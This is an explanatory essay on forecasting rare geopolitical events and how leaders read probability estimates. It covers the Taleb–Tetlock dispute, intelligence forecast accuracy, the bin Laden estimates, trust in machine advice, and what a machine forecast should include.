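The dispute began with forecasting tournaments. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) agreed that yes/no bets capture most real-world risks poorly. They later disagreed about what that paper had meant. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued against using single forecasts for things like pandemics and called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that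 the research was never meant to estimate how large disasters could be. IARPA had deliberately picked events that its question writers thought had a 10–90% chance of happening.

Tetlock and his co-authors see the two programmes as compatible because forecasting and deciding when to raise an alarm are separate jobs. A forecaster's skill determines how many false alarms a government must accept to catch a given share of real dangers. Policymakers then decide how many to accept, and someone who shares Taleb's fears can accept a great many. In an illustration based roughly on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of all events raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

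If those figures held for an event with a 1% base rate, about 3.1% of the superforecasters' alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary forecasters. With a 2% threshold, only the superforecasters' alarms would be worth acting on. This is the kind of practical benefit that Taleb's group asked Tetlock to demonstrate. But this holds only if the difference in skill is the same for rare events. Nobody knows how quickly the benefit of Tetlock's methods shrinks as events become rarer, but he and his co-authors concede that it should shrink toward zero.

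Taleb and his co-authors also ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% could matter to anyone. By the cost-loss rule, it matters only if the threshold lies between those figures, and even then it saves at most 2% of the loss. Still, 2% of the cost of a war would pay for a lot of forecasting. Tetlock's side chose a more favourable hypothetical, in which CIA briefings in autumn 2019 led the US president to raise his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Every precaution with a threshold between those figures would have become worthwhile.

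Their strongest argument is that precaution depends on probabilities. Anyone can invent a catastrophe that might follow from genetically modified crops or a particle collider, and no government can prepare for all of them. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, so it needs a way to identify them, which in practice means judging how likely the claimed catastrophes are.

A government can answer much of Taleb's objection by asking for the probability that a war will exceed each of several death tolls, such as 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million. Tetlock and his co-authors favour forecasts of the full range of outcomes for a war between the United States and China. This doesn't make the largest wars easier to forecast. Under Clauset's curve, wars ten times as large are about a third as common, so they add about three times as many expected deaths. Most of the expected harm therefore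 comes from the wars for which forecasters have the least evidence. Cheap measures that would limit any war, such as a hotline between the two militaries, are easier to justify than measures that are worthwhile only if the estimate for the largest wars is correct.

### When to set a forecast aside

Scott Alexander rejected two AI systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a verified US–China treaty to slow down AI because he thought the question was outside their range. He had also asked them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, they gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander found that agreement encouraging, but the question was also far from anything in the tournaments, since it runs for 14 years and depends on a new medical project. The main difference was that the treaty forecast was unwelcome, because his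 movement had put its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

Alexander did have a specific reason for doubt, since AI experts, including safety advocates, have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. That would be a good reason to discount a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, but it is less relevant to a treaty, which depends mostly on two governments. Doubts about range also don't justify a much higher number by themselves. Even with a generous base rate of 5% for such treaties, giving equal weight to the base rate and the 1% forecast produces only 2.3%. To believe that the treaty is likely, Alexander would need evidence of his own, such as knowledge that officials on both sides were already working on it.

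A user's decision to set a forecast aside is easiest to defend if they decided beforehand which questions the system couldn't answer, and would also have rejected a forecast they liked. If the systems had given the treaty 40%, would Alexander's movement have called the question out of range? The user should also say what estimate they will use instead, because otherwise they usually fall back on whatever they believed before asking.

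Alexander may not have needed to reject the number. In an essay for Edge, Taleb points out that it can make sense to publish a book that will probably flop, because a small chance of a very large success may be worth the cost. Similarly, if a campaign costs 1 and raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 1.5%, it is worthwhile if the treaty is worth more than 200. This calculation uses the change in probability, which neither system was asked to forecast. After seeing a draft of Alexander's article, FutureSearch added a feature for forecasting the effects of an action. Those forecasts are even harder to check, because the action is either taken or not, and the result of the other choice is never observed.

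The low forecasts are more directly relevant to how much to stake on the treaty. Whether the probability is 1%, 2.2% or even 10%, there will probably be no treaty, so a movement that has put nearly all its money into getting one has a reason to fund some work that would still be useful without it.

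## How leaders read and use probability estimates

Intelligence analysts sent leaders forecasts of wars and coups long before language models could make them. Research on those forecasts, and on the officials who read them, gives some idea of how a minister would interpret and use an AI's estimate of 2%.

### The accuracy of intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a number out of ten. One report called it very unlikely, or 1/10, that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Subject experts later judged what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Assigning every event the average rate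 would have scored 0.240. A score of 0.240 implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, so many of them were far from rare.

The analysts would have done even better with more confidence. Their probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points away from the observed frequencies, mostly because they were too close to 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 2.2 cut this error to about four points. Developers of machine forecasters use the same formula, and it has the same drawback here. It turns 1/10 into about 0.8%. The unit's scale had no step between 0 and 1/10, so the simplified version that Mandel and Barnes propose rounds this to zero, which would have changed the forecast for the war from "very unlikely" to impossible.

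*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, and again found good calibration but too little confidence.

### Overconfidence among officials

Friedman found the opposite problem among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 estimates in total.

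Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

They also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever claim the survey gave them. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 questions asked in two opposite versions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% rather than 100%. He recommends that analysts always consider several possible explanations or outcomes.

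Brief training made officials' estimates slightly more accurate. Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

Much of the difference probably arises because the Canadian analysts were writing considered reports on their own subjects, while Friedman's officials were answering a quick survey, mostly about current facts. A minister who reads a forecast between meetings is more like the surveyed officials, who were even more overconfident on the questions about the future.

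Friedman advises officials to treat something that seems unlikely as having a probability closer to 40% than to 10%. That makes sense for his paired questions, where one of the two statements was always true, but it would be bad advice about a coup in a stable country. An overconfident forecaster should move toward the base rate, which for such a coup may be 1%.

### Percentages and words

In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Critics of percentages fear that a precise figure makes a guess look scientific, and that leaders will therefore act on it too readily.

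*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. In one experiment, participants read about proposed operations and rated their support on a seven-point scale. One scenario was a hostage rescue with a 65% chance that the hostages were in the suspected compound, an 80% chance of getting them out alive if they were, and a 50% chance that American soldiers would be hurt or killed. Some participants saw these percentages, and others saw "likely", "very likely" and "even chance".

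The percentages made people more cautious. Among the 199 officials who saw only this scenario, average support for the rescue was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, and support for waiting for more information was almost a point higher with numbers. In a separate group of 208 officials, numbers also reduced support for this version of the rescue, but made no clear difference across all the scenarios. Numbers may have made officials more cautious because they are easier to combine. A reader can multiply 65% by 80% and see that the rescue has only a 52% chance of success, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

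When officials had to make the estimates themselves, those who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, because they chose more extreme values. This matters less for a machine forecast, which the official only has to read.

The rescue scenario included no probability below 35%, so the experiment doesn't show whether officials would react differently to 1% and 3%. Words can't convey that difference. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, note that a "remote" chance could be one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood word lists based on behavioural research better than the official American and British ones. Those lists would help an agency that insists on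 words, but a short list covering the whole scale will still put very different small probabilities under the same term.

### The search for Osama bin Laden

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, might be living. American intelligence had reportedly found the compound by following a man thought to have once carried bin Laden's messages. The man had said in a phone call he was "with the same people as before". If he was working for al-Qaeda again, the compound might well be bin Laden's, but it could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

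Analysts and officials discussed the question in about 40 intelligence reviews. At a meeting in March, according to an account that Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Most people estimated about 80%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%, and a few people said 40% or 30%.

Morell said later that they had all looked at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. He had taken part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction nine years earlier, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the prevailing view.

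Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. He ordered the raid, and American forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him. A week later, Obama told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation", as KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) recounts.

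Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the analysts should have given Obama a single probability that bin Laden was in the compound. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally plausible, that probability is their average, 69%. They would give the red team's 40% less weight because its instructions biased it downward, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. They think Obama gave the low estimates too much influence, perhaps out of caution or because people tend to fall back on 50/50 when a problem is complicated. A higher number might not have changed his decision, though, since he was willing to act at 50%. Bin Laden's presence in the compound also doesn't prove that 95% was the best estimate.

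Averaging probability estimates works only if the forecasters all have the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that one state will attack another. One discovers secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The combined estimate should be higher than either, and about 84% if the two discoveries are independent signs of an attack. An official comparing two AI forecasters therefore needs to know whether they were given the same reports.

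The spread of estimates was also a poor guide to whether Obama should wait for more intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the estimate, and express that confidence as how far the estimate might change as new information arrives. They illustrate this with three versions of a 70% estimate.

| What analysts expect from another month of work | Possible estimates after a month | Value of waiting |
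|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | equal chances of 60%, 70% and 80% | low |
| Some useful evidence | 75% chance of 80%, 20% chance of 50%, 5% chance of 0% | moderate |
| Possibly decisive evidence | 35% chance of 100%, 15% chance of 0%, 50% chance of no change | high |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70%, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should already have raised it. If Obama had heard only "70%, medium confidence", he couldn't have told these situations apart.

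Friedman and Zeckhauser claim that, for a decision that must be made now, a range of probabilities is logically equivalent to its midpoint. That is true for someone who wants the best result on average and has no reason to favour any part of the range. A government that wants to limit its greatest possible regret still needs to know the range. With small probabilities, the midpoint can also hide the source of the concern. Estimates of 0.1% and 9.9% average 5%, and nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate, so a leader should hear the reasoning behind that estimate.

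### Trust in advice from machines

Officials may accept a machine's advice too readily (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Most of the military research concerns finding and identifying targets, as does much of the publicly known use of AI in war. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command used Maven, an AI targeting system, extensively in the war against Iran. There seems to be no comparable public evidence that a government has based a decision about war on a machine forecaster's probability.

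In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, drawn from the public rather than from officials. The paper reports that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging, but cadets trained in AI are not typical of the people who decide on wars. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative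 of the average military right now".

An Israeli experiment found more resistance to machines. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", in which 2,015 military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, but explanations from the system reduced this aversion. If leaders react to forecasts the same way, they will be most likely to dismiss a machine's forecast when the stakes are highest.

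Officials may still come to over-trust AI forecasts with time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A system that puts the chance of a coup at 1% every month will usually seem right for years, whether or not 1% is correct, and officials may stop questioning it.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence on forecasting. In the study, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. Some used an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others used one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no probabilities. Both of the stronger assistants made people 24–28% more accurate than the control group.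 When the researchers left out one unusual question, the improvement was 41% with the superforecaster assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

Even a poor AI assistant can evidently help people forecast, perhaps by supplying relevant facts or prompting them to think again. So if officials forecast better with an AI's help, that doesn't show that its probabilities are sound. We also can't tell from six questions what happens with rare events, where neglecting the base rate does the most damage.

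### What should accompany a machine forecast

Suppose an AI system gives a 4% chance that state A will strike state B within 30 days. A leader who receives only that number can't tell whether it reflects new evidence, a choice of reference class or the system's usual caution. The table lists what the forecast should include, with an invented example and the closest experimental evidence for each item. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which is part of the evidence for the confidence item, reports experiments with national security professionals on the difference between probability and confidence.

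| Item | Example | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% a month | Indirectly: an assistant told to neglect base rates still improved people's forecasts |
| Reference class | Pairs of hostile neighbours in months without fighting | No test known |
| Main reason for departing from the base rate | Satellite pictures show A's field hospitals near the border | Partly: explanations reduced aversion to AI advice about targets |
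| Range | Separate runs gave 1% to 9% | Not for machine forecasts; Obama found a spread of estimates confusing |
| What would change it | 15% if A calls up its reserves this week, 3% if it doesn't | Partly: Friedman and Zeckhauser studied confidence, but not in machine forecasts |
| Record on similar questions | Of 60 earlier forecasts between 3% and 5%, two came true | Partly: Horowitz and Kahn found that it mattered how competent people were told an adviser was |

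The reason given for a forecast needs the most care, because an explanation can make people trust a forecast without making it better. Language models sometimes give a sensible reason and then a number that doesn't follow from it, as one did when it predicted Brazil's inflation. The developer can check for this by running the system again without the satellite pictures. If the forecast falls from 4% to 1%, the pictures were the reason. If it stays at 4%, the developer should tell the leader that the explanation doesn't account for the number.

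Analysts should give the main probability, 4%, first and then explain the highest and lowest runs. If they give only the range, leaders will face the same problem Obama did. A range of possible death tolls is a separate matter, and Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that analysts shouldn't reduce it to one figure.

A leader can use the conditional forecasts to decide what to watch for and to check whether the system's numbers are consistent. Forecasts of 15% with a call-up and 3% without one average 4% only if the chance of a call-up is about one in twelve. If the same system puts that chance at one in three, its overall forecast should be 7%, not 4%.

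Counts of forecasts and events are a more useful track record than a tournament ranking or an average Brier score, which mostly reflect ordinary questions. Two events in 60 forecasts is consistent with a rate of 4%, but also with 2%, and a leader can see at once how little evidence that is. If the system has never faced a similar question, the forecast should include that fact.

No published experiment seems to have given officials a machine forecast with all six items. Researchers could adapt the hostage-rescue experiment by giving some officials only the 4% and others the full version. The stated reason would be sound in half the cases and faulty in the rest. The full version would be an improvement only if it helped officials tell the sound forecasts from the faulty ones, since trusting both more would make some decisions worse.
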